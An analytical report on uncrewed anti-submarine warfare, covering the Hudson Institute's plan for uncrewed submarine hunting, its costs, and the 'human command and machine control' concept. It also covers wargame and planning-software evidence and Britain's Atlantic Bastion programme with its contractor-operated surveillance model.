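How much a delay matters depends on the target. A submarine that has to delay its attack on an aircraft carrier may need an update on the carrier's position, and coming up to receive one by radio exposes the submarine. A day's delay may make little difference to an attack on an airfield, which doesn't move. Some targets may even be within range before the submarine reaches a choke point. Suppression therefore protects ships at sea more than bases ashore, unless the hunters can keep it up almost continuously.

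Clark still argues for suppression. Shephard Media's *Subsea surveillance* (2026) reports that he opened a talk in April 2026 at UDT, an undersea defence conference in London, by arguing that ASW need not mean damaging or destroying submarines. He again drew on the Second World War. In 2020 he had traced this change of aim to the US Navy's "full-spectrum ASW" of the 2000s, which began to define success as keeping submarines from carrying out their missions.

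By that definition, a UAV with small weapons can succeed without sinking anything, so the vehicles have a lower standard to meet. But commanders would also find it harder to tell whether the campaign was working, because a submarine that has stopped attacking may be hiding from the hunters or waiting for orders.

### Heavier weapons at choke points

A government would sometimes want to destroy submarines, either to increase the opponent's losses or to reduce a long-term threat. The plan for this is to place very large UUVs armed with mines and heavyweight torpedoes outside ports and in straits. The submarines have to come to the UUVs, so the UUVs' low speed matters less than it would in a chase.

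The idea had support inside the US Navy. In the strategy paper *Embracing Underseas Robots*, Frandrup (2020), a serving commander, put offensive uses of UUVs before defensive ones, proposed an operating concept for offensive mining, and wanted the navy to introduce offensive uses gradually. At the time, the navy used UUVs mainly to deal with enemy mines, gather intelligence and survey the ocean, none of which involves attacking a submarine.

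The plan would free most American attack submarines to attack ships and targets ashore. Some would threaten the opponent's missile submarines, as in the 1980s, to tie down its attack submarines. In a later report, Clark and Walton warn that China and Russia are developing new approaches to ASW that could neutralise the American advantage under water. If those approaches work, both sides would find it harder to operate submarines near the other's coast, and this part of the plan would be riskier than it looked in 2020.

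Most of the effort in the plan goes to the forward campaign. If that campaign failed or too many submarines got past it, the same types of uncrewed vehicle would help to protect groups of ships.

### The cost argument

The Hudson Institute compared the costs of the crewed and uncrewed methods over one month. In one set of scenarios, Chinese submarines try to pass through straits in the Western Pacific; in the other, Russian submarines try to pass through the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap. The report concludes that the uncrewed force would save enough on operations to cover its purchase price in less than a year of sustained ASW. But the published summary does not give the number of vehicles the opponent destroys or how long each one stays on patrol, so readers cannot use it to check the result.

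Figures in the Australian model allow a rough check of the claim. Milledge and colleagues take most of their operating costs from 2020 work by Clark and others, probably the same report, so the check can show whether the claim is arithmetically plausible but isn't independent evidence that the costs are right.

| Ship, aircraft or sensor | Operating cost per hour (US$) | Purchase price (US$) |
|---|---|---|
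| P-8A patrol aircraft | 9,111 | 185 million |
| Destroyer (Hobart class) | 8,562 | 2.36 billion |
| Nuclear-powered attack submarine (Virginia class) | 8,447 | 3.1 billion |
| Medium USV (Sea Hunter) | 1,142 | 20 million |
| Long-endurance UAV (SeaGuardian) | 649 | 29 million |
| Movable seabed sonar | 117 | 2 million |

Replacing one destroyer with one medium USV would save $7,420 an hour, or about $5.3 million over a 30-day month, so a $20 million vessel would pay for itself in less than four months. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Navy agreed in July 2020 to pay about $35 million for one medium USV prototype. At that price, the vessel would pay for itself in six to seven months, so the claim that it would take less than a year is plausible.

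However, the payback time depends heavily on the type of vessel. The Australian model also includes a larger USV at $240 million, which would take nearly four years to repay its price at the same hourly saving. If a navy hunted submarines for only three months of the year, even the $35 million vessel would need more than two years. If an opponent sank the vessel after three months, the buyer would be left with a loss.

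The report also counts the same savings twice, which is a bigger problem. It argues that the navy need not give up crewed ships, because the uncrewed force would pay for itself, and also that destroyers and submarines would be free for other work. But a destroyer moved from hunting submarines to defending a carrier against aircraft still needs fuel, maintenance and a crew. The navy would get more work from its fleet, which may well be worth the price of the USVs, but its total spending would fall only if it operated its crewed ships less.

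To speed adoption, the report suggests buying one fewer frigate, one fewer destroyer and one fewer attack submarine over several years and spending the money on uncrewed ASW. At the prices above, the submarine alone would pay for about 88 medium USVs at $35 million each, not counting any sonar or weapons excluded from that price. However, the submarine would serve for about three decades and could do many jobs that the USVs couldn't. The Hudson Institute concedes that this particular trade might be undesirable, for instance because of its effect on shipyards, and offers it to show how modest the change in spending would be.

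The plan also assumes that the vehicles will work together. According to the Hudson Institute, all the technologies existed in 2020, but navies were not yet using some of them as proposed, and the change would take five to ten years. Navy Matters' *Just Claim It* (2020), a post on a pseudonymous blog, criticises the plan for an "utter lack of any proof of concept". The post was based only on a news article about the report, but the objection is fair. A navy may own a good towed array, a reliable USV and a suitable small torpedo without having shown that together they can detect, follow and attack a submarine. The US Navy also planned to equip its medium USVs for surveillance and electronic warfare before ASW.

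### What other studies add

The Defense Science Board had recommended large numbers of cheap UUVs four years earlier. Choke point control and ASW were two of the four missions it suggested. Like the Hudson plan, its proposals relied on having enough vehicles that losing one would matter little.

The board also looked at why earlier American UUV programmes had failed. The Pentagon had cancelled three of them, two for mine reconnaissance and one for a vehicle that could switch between missions. In the board's account, the navy kept treating UUVs like submarines and giving them too many difficult tasks. Costs rose and schedules slipped. Batteries limited how long the vehicles could stay out, underwater sound links carried little data, and only over short distances, and recovering a vehicle at sea was difficult and expensive.

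The board's remedy was to stop insisting on stealth. A UUV could snorkel like a diesel-electric submarine and communicate by radio while near the surface. Larger vehicles could carry smaller ones to their patrol areas, and some would not need to return. This would work well where the opponent had few patrol aircraft. Close to a defended port, aircraft could find and attack a snorkelling UUV, as they did U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. The board accepted the risk of losing individual vehicles, but a navy would still need enough of them to survive to keep up the search.

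The board proposed experiments of up to two years, each with a fixed price target for the vehicle, and expected the results to change both the designs and the tactics. It did not claim to have proved that any of this would work. Its report shows that the idea of using many cheap vehicles had official support before 2020, but not how many submarines they would find.

*Littoral Undersea Warfare in 2025* (Bindi, Kaslik and colleagues, 2005), a study by officers at the US Naval Postgraduate School, came closer to that question. The officers modelled how uncrewed and conventional forces, including alternatives named Tripwire and War of Machines, would reach coastal waters, send data, and search for and track submarines. They treated the study as a source of insight and called for more work on the new technologies. They also assumed that the United States would probably not face an equal at sea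 for twenty years, so they planned against regional powers, a smaller problem than large Chinese or Russian submarine fleets.

The strongest independent support comes from Milledge and colleagues, who compared forty possible Australian fleets between 2025 and 2040, with uncrewed systems making up between 0% and 20% of each fleet's annual cost. In a demanding wartime scenario, the crewed fleet covered about 6% of the area it was supposed to survey. Coverage rose to about 22% when 5% of the budget was moved to large uncrewed vehicles, to 51% with 10%, and to 100% with 20%. Large USVs such as Sea Hunter searched the most water per dollar of operating cost, which fits the Hudson plan's reliance on them.

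The percentages should be read with caution. In theory, the crewed fleet could search 1.2 to 1.5 million square nautical miles a day, and the scenario required just under 1.2 million. The 6% result must therefore depend heavily on the model's rules for how many ships and aircraft are available and how they are assigned to areas.

Sonar range matters at least as much. The model calculates the area that a vessel can search in a day as

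πr² + 2rd

where r is the range of its sensor and d is the distance it travels. Sea Hunter covers 360 nautical miles a day at 15 knots, so with a range of 37.8 nautical miles it searches about 31,700 square nautical miles. Andrade Santos gives active sonar a range of only a few kilometres against the quietest submarines. At five kilometres, or 2.7 nautical miles, the same vessel would search about 2,000 square nautical miles, one-sixteenth as much. A frigate with the same array would lose just as much range, so the USV might still be the cheaper searcher, but either fleet would leave far more water unsearched.

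In the model, every vehicle also starts in its patrol area and can refuel there, and communications always work. The model omits currents, sea conditions and the way sound travels through water. Milledge and colleagues acknowledge these limits and want later versions to include geography and travel time. Their results concern surveillance, so they provide no evidence about suppression or attack.

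In the model, replacing crewed ships with uncrewed vehicles increases coverage up to a point, after which coverage falls because too few crewed ships remain to manage the vehicles. A frigate or destroyer can manage up to 24 large USVs, while a patrol aircraft can manage none. These limits are assumptions, and changing them would move the point at which coverage starts to fall.

Clark favours a looser connection between crewed and uncrewed forces. According to Fabey, in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*, Clark argues that teaming the two doesn't make the best use of either, and Hudson recommended more operations by uncrewed systems alone on the basis of its wargames. People would still be in charge under the 2020 plan, but many operators would work from patrol aircraft or stations ashore, so the number of frigates and destroyers would not limit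 the uncrewed force as it does in the Australian model.

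## What does "human command and machine control" mean?

"Human command and machine control" is the Hudson Institute's name for its division of work between people and software. The institute presented its anti-submarine plan at a public event on 19 October 2020. Eight months earlier, *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020) had used the phrase for a way of commanding large numbers of small units on land, at sea and in the air. Clark, a former submariner, worked on both studies.

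The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology for the Pentagon, sponsored *Mosaic Warfare*. DARPA had announced the concept in 2017, and Patt had been deputy director of the office responsible for it. The study therefore comes from people who favoured the concept, although they acknowledge much of what they could not test.

Clark and colleagues want to replace some large, expensive units with a larger number of simpler ones. For example, a frigate and several USVs might replace three destroyers. The smaller units could combine in many ways, so an enemy would find it harder to predict what they would do. But a human staff would struggle to plan for so many units, and jamming might cut them off from a distant headquarters.

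Armed forces already use mission command, in which a superior states the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it, especially when they lose contact. Clark and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because a junior commander has no planning staff and may decide badly or fall back on habits that the enemy can predict. They want software to do the planning staff's work.

### From task to action

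The commander first works out an overall approach that fits the orders from superiors, then enters the tasks and an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness through a computer interface. In a submarine hunt, the task might be to search a strait for three days and follow any submarine that appears, without losing more than two vehicles.

The software finds out which units it can reach and keeps their number small enough for one commander to manage. The commander then picks which of these units the software may use, and might, for instance, hold back two USVs to protect a tanker.

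Next, the software queries each available unit about what it could contribute. Clark and colleagues call the replies bids and compare the process to a ride-hailing app finding a driver who is close enough and has a suitable car. A bid contains data such as the unit's position, speed, mechanical condition and equipment. A bid is better the more the unit would add to the chance of success.

Suppose a seabed sensor detects a submarine, and two USVs bid to follow it. One is 30 nautical miles away with fuel for 20 hours, and the other is 60 nautical miles away with fuel for 300. At 15 knots, they would arrive after two and four hours respectively. If the submarine moves off at 10 knots in an unknown direction, it could be anywhere within about 1,260 square nautical miles when the nearer vessel arrives, and within about 5,030 when the farther one does. The nearer vessel is therefore better for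 finding the submarine and the farther one for following it all week, so the software might send both.

The software then simulates combinations of units and tactics and proposes one or more candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. Each plan lists the units, movements and tactics for every task. Software can try far more combinations than a staff can, so it may propose a plan no officer would have considered. Clark and colleagues think an unusual plan might work better in practice than its calculated chance of success suggests, because the enemy would not expect it.

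The software could make these predictions quickly by using machine learning models trained on earlier operations. Deep neural networks need large amounts of data that closely resemble the new situation, while some other methods need less. Navies have fought very few submarines since 1945, so anti-submarine software would probably have to use methods that need less data or rely on data from exercises and simulations.

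The commander and staff check the proposed plans against their strategy. If none is suitable, the commander changes the task and runs the software again. Once the commander chooses a plan, the staff send out the orders, though Clark and colleagues expect software to do this later. The units carry out their parts and report when they finish, can't continue, or meet something the commander has asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy force.

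Clark and colleagues contrast this with a system that would choose its own tasks, write its own orders and approve its own plan. They do not propose building one, but they expect commanders to examine the software's proposals closely at first and accept them more readily as it builds a good record. Human checking could therefore decrease without any change in the formal division of work.

DARPA was already developing software for the bidding. DARPA's *ACK*, a page on its programme Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, describes a marketplace of military capabilities that uses methods from online commerce and includes underwater forces. One difficulty is that most units already have a task, so the software has to compare its value with that of the new one. The marketplace would also let a unit offer an effect without revealing its method. This would suit submarine forces, which guard their positions,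 but a commander might then have to approve a plan without knowing how part of it worked.

According to DARPA (2020), the Air Force used this software in a demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air defence batteries from 31 August to 4 September 2020. The software had therefore been tested outside the laboratory by the time the Hudson Institute published its plan, but the demonstration does not show that bidding helps to find submarines.

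### Command that follows communications

Clark and colleagues propose fitting the command structure to the available communications, an approach they call context-centric command, control and communications. A commander controls the forces he or she can reach, and the structure changes when the connections change. Planners usually do the reverse, deciding who will command whom and then trying to build a communications network to support that structure.

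Suppose an officer in a patrol aircraft is directing twelve vehicles when jamming cuts off five of them. If an officer on a frigate can still reach those five, the software puts them under that officer's command. It also tries to keep closely related tasks under one commander, because two commanders who cannot talk to each other may work against each other. The separate groups exchange information whenever they can.

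A later Hudson Institute study assigns command to the point in the network with the most connections among those with a qualified person. If an uncrewed relay has fifteen connections, a frigate nine and an aircraft six, the frigate takes command. *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, a 2021 set of slides by Walton, describes this adaptation of the command structure as one of the functions of machine control.

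That gives software a part in deciding who commands, which a senior officer normally decides. Senior officers could keep control of that decision by approving the rule and a list of eligible commanders in advance. Even so, the number of connections is a poor measure of who understands the situation. The aircraft's crew may have followed a faint contact for six hours, while the frigate's officers have only just learned of it. The frigate's captain may also lack the aircraft commander's authority to attack. Command could change hands frequently in ASW, because submerged vehicles are often out of communication.

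### The three wargames

The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), which published *Mosaic Warfare*, compared the new method with the existing one in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, American forces evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an attempt to overthrow it. In the second, they faced a regional power that was attacking its neighbours. In the third and hardest, they had to weaken a network of missiles, radars and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya. The enemy in this game also had submarines in the Indian Ocean, but none of the three games specifically tested submarine hunting.

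Two American teams played each scenario, with forces of roughly equal overall capability. The Traditional team had the kind of force the Pentagon was planning to buy, and planned by hand. The Mosaic team had a larger number of smaller units. Its command cell set the strategy and divided the work among three planning cells, each with a simplified version of the planning software.

Each turn covered two to six hours of fighting. The enemy followed a script, which the referees could adjust. A computer model calculated the results without any randomness, so the same moves always produced the same outcome.

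Much of the technology did not exist, so CSBA assumed that it would work. The players faced some jamming, but the radios of all Mosaic units were compatible, and at least one unit in each force could contact its commander from time to time. The software offered three plans each turn. Players who rejected all three could not write their own and had to change the task and run the software again. The designers set this rule to stop players from returning to familiar tactics.

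The players soon accepted the software and most of its plans, including some unusual combinations of forces. Clark and colleagues count this as evidence that commanders can come to trust such a system. They also concede that players tended to accept plans with little questioning, and they attribute this to the simplicity of the software and its descriptions of units. Players who could neither examine a plan in detail nor write their own had little chance to show whether their trust was justified.

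Clark and colleagues measured how complex a force would look to an enemy by counting the ways its sensors, command posts and weapons could combine, then taking the natural logarithm of that number. If three destroyers can share data and each provides a sensor, a command post and a weapon, they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, for a score of 3.3. A force with ten sensors, four command posts and eight weapon carriers has 320 combinations, for a score of 5.8.

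In the East African game, at least three-quarters of the Mosaic forces scored higher than three-quarters of the Traditional ones. But a force of many small, connected units will score well almost by definition, whether or not the combinations are useful. The enemy was also scripted and could not become confused, so the games did not show that complexity slows an opponent's decisions. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using live opponents in future.

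The Mosaic team also carried out more actions at once, though it had more people to plan them. The gap narrowed in the East African game because returning players on the Traditional team left more of the details to their subordinate units. The team thus achieved part of the gain through ordinary mission command, without new software. But when the Traditional force began to suffer losses, its planners returned to detailed tactics and spent so long on the fifth turn that they had no time for the sixth.

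The Mosaic cells took less time to issue orders, and their planning times varied less. Players regarded the software's plans as 85% complete and spent their time adjusting them. Clark and colleagues accept that the Traditional team might have been faster with a tool for predicting results, although it would still have had to assemble its forces by hand.

The teams in the East African game also differed in overmatch, the ratio of one side's fighting strength to the other's in an engagement. The Mosaic team first spread its forces over many attacks, accepting a lower ratio and higher losses. It then concentrated them on the main missile sites and later spread them out again. It lost more units than the Traditional team, but most were small or uncrewed, and together they cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's losses. The Mosaic team reached its objectives in two of the game's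 three phases, while the Traditional team was still attacking missile launchers in the last.

The Mosaic team differed from its rival in its forces, its software and its number of planners, so the games cannot show how much the software contributed. A better test would add one team with small units but no planning software, and another with ordinary ships and the software. The concept's supporters designed the games, and three games are too few to establish a general result.

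Such games are more useful for finding out what commanders need. The players wanted to know how a proposed force would manoeuvre, what communications it required and why the software had included each unit. A commander approving a submarine search would need the same information, along with a map of where each sensor could detect a submarine.

### Evidence from working software

Later experiments used working software, though not for ASW. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series called DASH, in which software and human staff made plans for simulated battles. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second experiment the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people needed about 16 minutes for three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited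 to the weather.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rates the software's accuracy in that experiment as equal to people's. It says that in one case, changing a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid plans from 70% to over 90%. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account of the third experiment, reports that 97% of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48% of the plans people made in about 19 minutes.

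If people's plans fail that often, a few mistakes by the software are not a good reason to reject it. But the comparison is between the best software and human performance in general. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so the organizers added its effects by hand. This limitation would matter more in ASW, where water conditions determine what a sensor can detect.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026) warn in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that outsiders cannot easily judge how mature such systems are, because military developers publish little about them.

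Fast planning also matters less against a submarine than in an air battle. At 20 knots, a submarine travels about five nautical miles in the 16 minutes the Air Force staff needed to write three plans, and 40 in the two hours an aircraft takes to arrive. Software would probably help more by revising plans for dozens of vehicles over several weeks, which would exhaust a human staff. Someone would still have to check the plans, and at two minutes each, checking ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write three.

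### Who decides what in a submarine hunt

The Hudson Institute sets out the main division between human and machine roles in ASW. Software develops search plans and modifies them in real time. Operators review the plans before and during the search, guide the software and override it when necessary. Commanders direct attacks and approve the search plans. The table combines these rules with the Mosaic procedure. The table's entries on setting the task, classification, tracking and assessment are an interpretation, because the Hudson Institute assigns those decisions in less detail.

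| Step | What software does | What an operator does | What only a commander does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Lists the units it can reach | Checks the condition of the units | Sets the aim, area and acceptable losses, and chooses which units to use |
| Search plan | Compares bids, simulates searches and proposes plans | Reviews the plans and corrects errors | Approves a plan |
| Search and detection | Directs vehicles, revises the plan and reports contacts | Monitors, guides and overrides | Approves changes that go beyond the original limits |
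| Classification | Compares the contact with known sounds and suggests what it is | Examines the evidence and asks for another look | Decides whether the evidence justifies committing scarce forces |
| Tracking and trailing | Assigns vehicles and arranges handovers | Monitors the track and overrides | Decides which submarines to follow and at what risk |
| Attack | Predicts the submarine's position and proposes a vehicle and weapon | Checks the target's position and looks for friendly forces nearby | Orders the attack |
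| Assessment | Collects reports and updates the track | Judges whether the weapon had any effect | Decides whether to attack again or change the aim |

The human is thus on the loop during a search and in the loop for an attack. This division does not settle how many vehicles an operator could supervise in this way.

The division is least clear when software changes a plan that a commander has approved. Suppose a commander approves a search of two straits, with ten vehicles in each. Overnight, the software moves eight vehicles from the southern strait to investigate a doubtful contact in the north, and a submarine escapes through the south. Moving vehicles is a control function, but this move also increased the risk in the south, and whether to accept that risk is a command decision.

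The commander could have prevented this by requiring at least six vehicles in each strait. Approving a plan therefore gives the commander little control unless the approval includes such limits. Very tight limits will make the software stop for permission so often that the commander loses much of the benefit of automation, while very loose ones may soon let the search differ greatly from the approved plan.

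Mines do not fit the table well either. A commander can decide when and where to lay a mine. Once armed, it can attack any vessel that matches its settings without a further order, so the decision to lay it has to serve as the decision to attack.

### Is choosing among options still command?

Formally, a commander who selects a machine-made plan is still in command, because he or she orders the action and is responsible for the result. Commanders have long chosen among plans written by their staffs, and they were still considered to be in command.

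Clark argues in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare* that machine control would strengthen mission command by helping junior officers improvise when they lose contact with headquarters. In *DoD's JADC2 Strategy Should Empower Mission Command*, Clark and Patt want mission command to replace central control as the default. A distant headquarters has to decide several steps ahead in case it loses contact, while a commander on the spot can wait for better information.

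This argument applies fairly well to ASW. An officer near a strait may know how sound is travelling there that day and which vehicle has a faulty array. Planning software could let that officer use this knowledge without a large staff, while headquarters would still set the aim and the limits.

Clark and Patt also expect different junior commanders to make different choices, which would make American forces harder to predict. Their proposed software could weaken this advantage. To save time, it would adapt "playbooks" of earlier real or simulated operations. If every commander used the same playbooks, their plans might become more alike, and an enemy who watched enough searches might learn the pattern. Clark wants the software to look beyond earlier operations and doctrine, but the more unusual a plan is, the less evidence there will be that it works.

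Mission command also depends on what people leave unsaid. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* quotes the American air force strategist John Boyd, who compared mission command to a contract in which the subordinate serves the superior's intent and the superior allows wide freedom in how to do so. An officer ordered to follow a submarine might break off if it entered neutral waters, even if nobody had mentioned that possibility, whereas a vehicle might continue unless someone had entered the limit beforehand. Machine control can therefore support mission command between people, but commanders cannot simply extend the same relationship to the vehicles.

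A more serious worry is that whoever frames the options makes much of the decision. Suppose a submarine will leave through one of two straits of the same size. By Koopman's formula, if all the vehicles search one strait with a coverage (wvt/A) of 1, they have a 63% chance of finding a submarine that uses it. If they divide equally between the two straits, they have a 39% chance of finding the submarine, whichever strait it uses.

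If the submarine is equally likely to use either strait, concentrating the vehicles in one gives an overall chance of 32%, so dividing them is better. If the submarine has an 80% chance of using the northern strait, concentrating them there raises the overall chance to 51%. The two plans are equally good when that probability is about 62%. The software's ranking of the plans therefore depends on an estimate that the commander can see and change.

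But the commander might do better to leave both straits and keep the vehicles around an aircraft carrier. Software that ranks plans by their chance of finding a submarine in the straits would put this plan last, so it would not be among the three best. The person who chose that measure would have excluded the option before the commander saw any plans.

Something similar could have happened in the CSBA games. The software gave each plan a single score that combined the plan's expected effectiveness with how well it met the commander's instructions. Clark and colleagues say that the score did not truly measure a force's capability, yet the teams focused on it when choosing a plan.

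People may also give too much weight to a computer's recommendation, which is called automation bias. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that this bias can blur the line between helping with a decision and making it, especially under pressure. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment on both, in which West Point cadets and members of the public identified military targets with help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. It also notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings.

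An enemy might also influence the options. The later Hudson Institute study warns that feints could teach unsupervised software that a bad plan had worked. The enemy could, for example, have an old submarine turn back whenever it met a certain pattern of USVs. The software might then keep proposing that pattern against a better submarine.

Defenders of the scheme can reply that human staffs also frame options, and that some tell commanders what they want to hear. In the CSBA games, players could change their estimate of the enemy, the priority of each task and their preference for crewed or uncrewed forces. By comparing the resulting proposals, they learned something about how the software reached them. Few commanders would have time to make a human staff rewrite its plan so often.

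That reply is convincing where commanders can also change the plan itself. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) imagine staff who correct machine-made plans by speaking, sketching or moving units on a virtual map, and who can forbid particular actions. This leaves more of the decision to people than the CSBA rule, which only let players revise the task and try again. McDowell and colleagues also warn against automating away the discussion and repetition that help staffs understand a plan together. A commander who has only chosen a plan from a list may find it harder to see when the plan is failing.

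Commanders usually have time to ask for alternatives to a search plan, and they can correct a mistake by moving the vehicles. In an attack, they have less time and less chance to correct a mistake. They may have to choose between firing at a contact and losing it, and the software may already have labelled that contact an enemy submarine. If the label is wrong, giving commanders better attack plans to choose from will not help.

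## How far have navies moved in this direction?

By December 2026 Britain had signed a framework agreement with a company to use uncrewed vehicles to listen for submarines in the North Atlantic, and the United States had sent an uncrewed vessel to sea with an aircraft carrier. Both are steps towards the Hudson Institute's plan, but crewed ships, aircraft and submarines would still do the attacking. Britain has also announced large UUVs to hunt and destroy submarines, which it hopes to have by 2030.

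How close a programme comes to the plan depends on three things: whether its machines search, track or attack; whether they work near the opponent's ports and straits or protect home waters; and whether they are in service, tested or only planned. Announcements often leave the last point unclear.

### A listening service in the North Atlantic

Atlantic Bastion is the Royal Navy's programme for finding submarines in the North Atlantic and guarding the cables and pipelines on its seabed. Ministers launched it in December 2025. The UK government's *UK unveils new undersea warfare technology to counter threat from Russia* describes the programme as a way to "find, track and, if required, act" against adversaries. By then, the Ministry of Defence and industry had committed £14 million that year to development and testing.

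The first phase, Atlantic Net, is a surveillance service for the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The British Ministry of Defence's *Project Cabot* (2025), a notice to companies published in May, called it "ASW as a service". Companies would operate vessels with small crews or none, software would sort the acoustic data, and naval staff in an operations centre would analyse what remained. In October, the ministry's *ATLANTIC NET* (2025) called it underwater intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance as a service. This name was more accurate, since ASW includes attack and neither notice gave the companies any part in that.

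From January 2026 the navy spent four months testing equipment from smaller companies. *UK testing industry platforms as part of Hybrid Navy* (Barton, 2026) lists seabed listening devices, USVs with towed arrays, UAVs that drop sonobuoys, UUVs and acoustic floats. The Hudson Institute had proposed nearly the same set of sensors for the same stretch of water. The navy called the demonstrations successful, but this is hard to assess without figures for detection range or false alarms.

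On 10 November 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced a framework agreement with Ocean Infinity Solutions, part of a British group that surveys the seabed with robotic vehicles. Its *£90 million investment for new drones and sensors to protect undersea cables* describes a single surveillance service that would give crewed warships and Astute-class attack submarines earlier warning of threats, which those vessels would then hunt.

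Atlantic Net is already late. In October 2025 the ministry expected to choose a company by 17 December. In the spring, *UK set to decide Atlantic Net mission partner* (Scott, 2026) reported that the ministry would decide before the end of May and have the first service running by the end of 2026. The ministry announced the agreement in November, and El Español's *La Marina de Reino Unido sopesa privatizar la caza de submarinos rusos* (2026) gives September 2027 as the date for initial service. The British government wants to cut the usual time for buying military equipment from four years to two, and Atlantic Net would still come fairly close, at 28 months from the first notice.

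The price has also changed, from an estimated £20 million before tax in the May 2025 notice to £90 million for the framework, although the two figures may not cover the same work. Even the larger sum is small compared with the cost of watching the gap mainly with aircraft, which a 2023 estimate put at 58 million euros a month. At that rate, £90 million (about 108 million euros) would pay for less than two months. If Ocean Infinity can keep a useful watch for a year for £90 million, the navy will have got good value. The announcement does not give the number of vehicles or the length of the service, so outsiders cannot yet compare the costs properly.

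The Royal Navy has used underwater gliders, which drift up and down through the water for months, since 2015. Marine Technology News' *Teledyne Marine Wins UK Royal Navy Contract for AUVs and Floats* (2026), which relays a company statement, reports an order for more gliders and floats to support Atlantic Bastion. The gliders and floats measure conditions in the water and don't look for submarines themselves.

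### Who commands a contractor's vehicles?

The ministry calls its model "contractor owned, contractor operated, naval oversight", or COCONO. A company finances, owns and runs the vehicles, and the navy buys the data. According to El Español, the Royal Navy keeps military command, intelligence analysis and final authority over weapons. Civilian specialists in Ocean Infinity's onshore centres control the vessels and process the data.

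Suppose a seabed sensor south-east of Iceland picks up a faint tone. Software flags it as a possible submarine and passes it to a naval analyst in the operations centre, who agrees. The information goes to the Maritime Operational Commander, the naval officer ashore whom the service is meant to inform, and the commander sends a patrol aircraft. So far, the chain of command is the same as it would be if the navy owned the sensor.

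The commander may also want one of the contractor's vessels to leave its patrol area and follow the contact. A commander can order a frigate's captain to do that, but a company only has to do what its contract requires, and the people steering the vessel are not under naval discipline. The ministry describes the service as "directed by the Royal Navy", so the contract presumably provides for such requests. It would also have to specify how quickly the company must respond and whether it must risk a vessel in a storm or close to a Russian warship.

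Under COCONO, the navy keeps command but delegates much of the control to a company, which delegates some of it to software. A naval officer may therefore have to ask a civilian to override the software, whereas military operators could do so themselves in the Hudson Institute's plan.

Who sorts the data matters even more than who steers the vehicles. If software discards a recording before a naval analyst hears it, the navy could miss a submarine passing through the gap. The 2025 notice leaves open whether the company or the navy would set the threshold for passing a sound on. The navy could protect itself by requiring the contractor to keep every raw recording and having naval analysts check a sample of the rejected ones.

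The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the argument for cheap, expendable vehicles. A private owner that has borrowed to build its fleet has good reason to avoid losses unless the government promises to pay for them. Ocean Infinity's fleet includes large support vessels that launch underwater vehicles and would be expensive to lose. The problem hardly arises in peacetime, when Russian submarines pass without shooting, but it would strain the service most in a war, when the navy would most need it.

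Supporters of the model can answer that the navy has too few ships and sailors to watch the gap itself, and that a company with vessels already at sea can start sooner. This is a reasonable case for peacetime surveillance, but the government may take the model further. According to Shephard Media's *Royal Navy explores new commercial models to accelerate autonomous capability* (2026), the Defence Finance and Investment Strategy of 1 December 2026 signalled that industry could own, operate and finance parts of the future fleet. UA.News' *Britain will enlist private companies to search for Russian submarines* (2026) adds that the government is considering a similar approach for Atlantic Shield, its air and missile defence programme, and Atlantic Strike, its long-range attack programme. A contractor might then own a vessel that carries a weapon, which would make it much harder to keep the company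 out of the decision to use it.

Private money may also be slow to arrive. *Britain publishes long-awaited defence finance blueprint, promises reform* (2026) reports that some investors say companies need to see contracts rather than strategies and plans.

### The vessels Britain plans to own

The navy also wants uncrewed vessels of its own. The Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (June 2026) set out four types, two of them for ASW: Type 92, an uncrewed underwater sensing platform, and Type 93, an extra-large UUV. The ministry aims to have its first extra-large UUVs in service by 2030 and to add more vessels of both types in the years after that.

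The UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, published alongside the plan, describes the purpose of Type 92 and Type 93 more plainly. Type 92 would hunt submarines across the North Atlantic in support of new frigates. Type 93 would work with crewed attack submarines to "seek and destroy enemy submarines". This is much closer to offensive ASW than anything in the Atlantic Net contract.

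But the phrase leaves it unclear whether the UUV would fire a weapon or find a target for the crewed submarine to attack. In the spring, Scott had written only that Type 93 could include the ability to deploy lethal effects. The investment plan mentions payloads developed through AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, but doesn't name a weapon. The vehicle itself is further along, and Naval News' *UK DIP Details Platform Types to Underpin Royal Navy Hybrid Force Structure* shows an extra-large UUV called Herne, from the British company BAE Systems, on sea trials.

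The investment plan gives £1.5 billion over four years for the "Hybrid Navy", the mix of crewed and uncrewed vessels, and elsewhere lists an additional £1.5 billion to support Atlantic Bastion. These sums probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. Some of the Hybrid Navy money also pays for uncrewed missile and radar vessels, and for drones to fly from aircraft carriers, rather than for hunting submarines.

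The vessels may not arrive on time. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, concludes in *£298bn defence plan lays foundations for SDR delivery, but cost pressures remain* that the ministry has limited assurance that it can deliver everything in the investment plan. The plan was still £1.2 billion short over four years when the government published it. *The Hybrid Navy and the United Kingdom's Defence Investment Plan* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, notes that recent British ships and their systems have all arrived years late. FPRI was writing about the crewed vessel that is to replace Britain's destroyers, but the Type 93 is at least as new a design.

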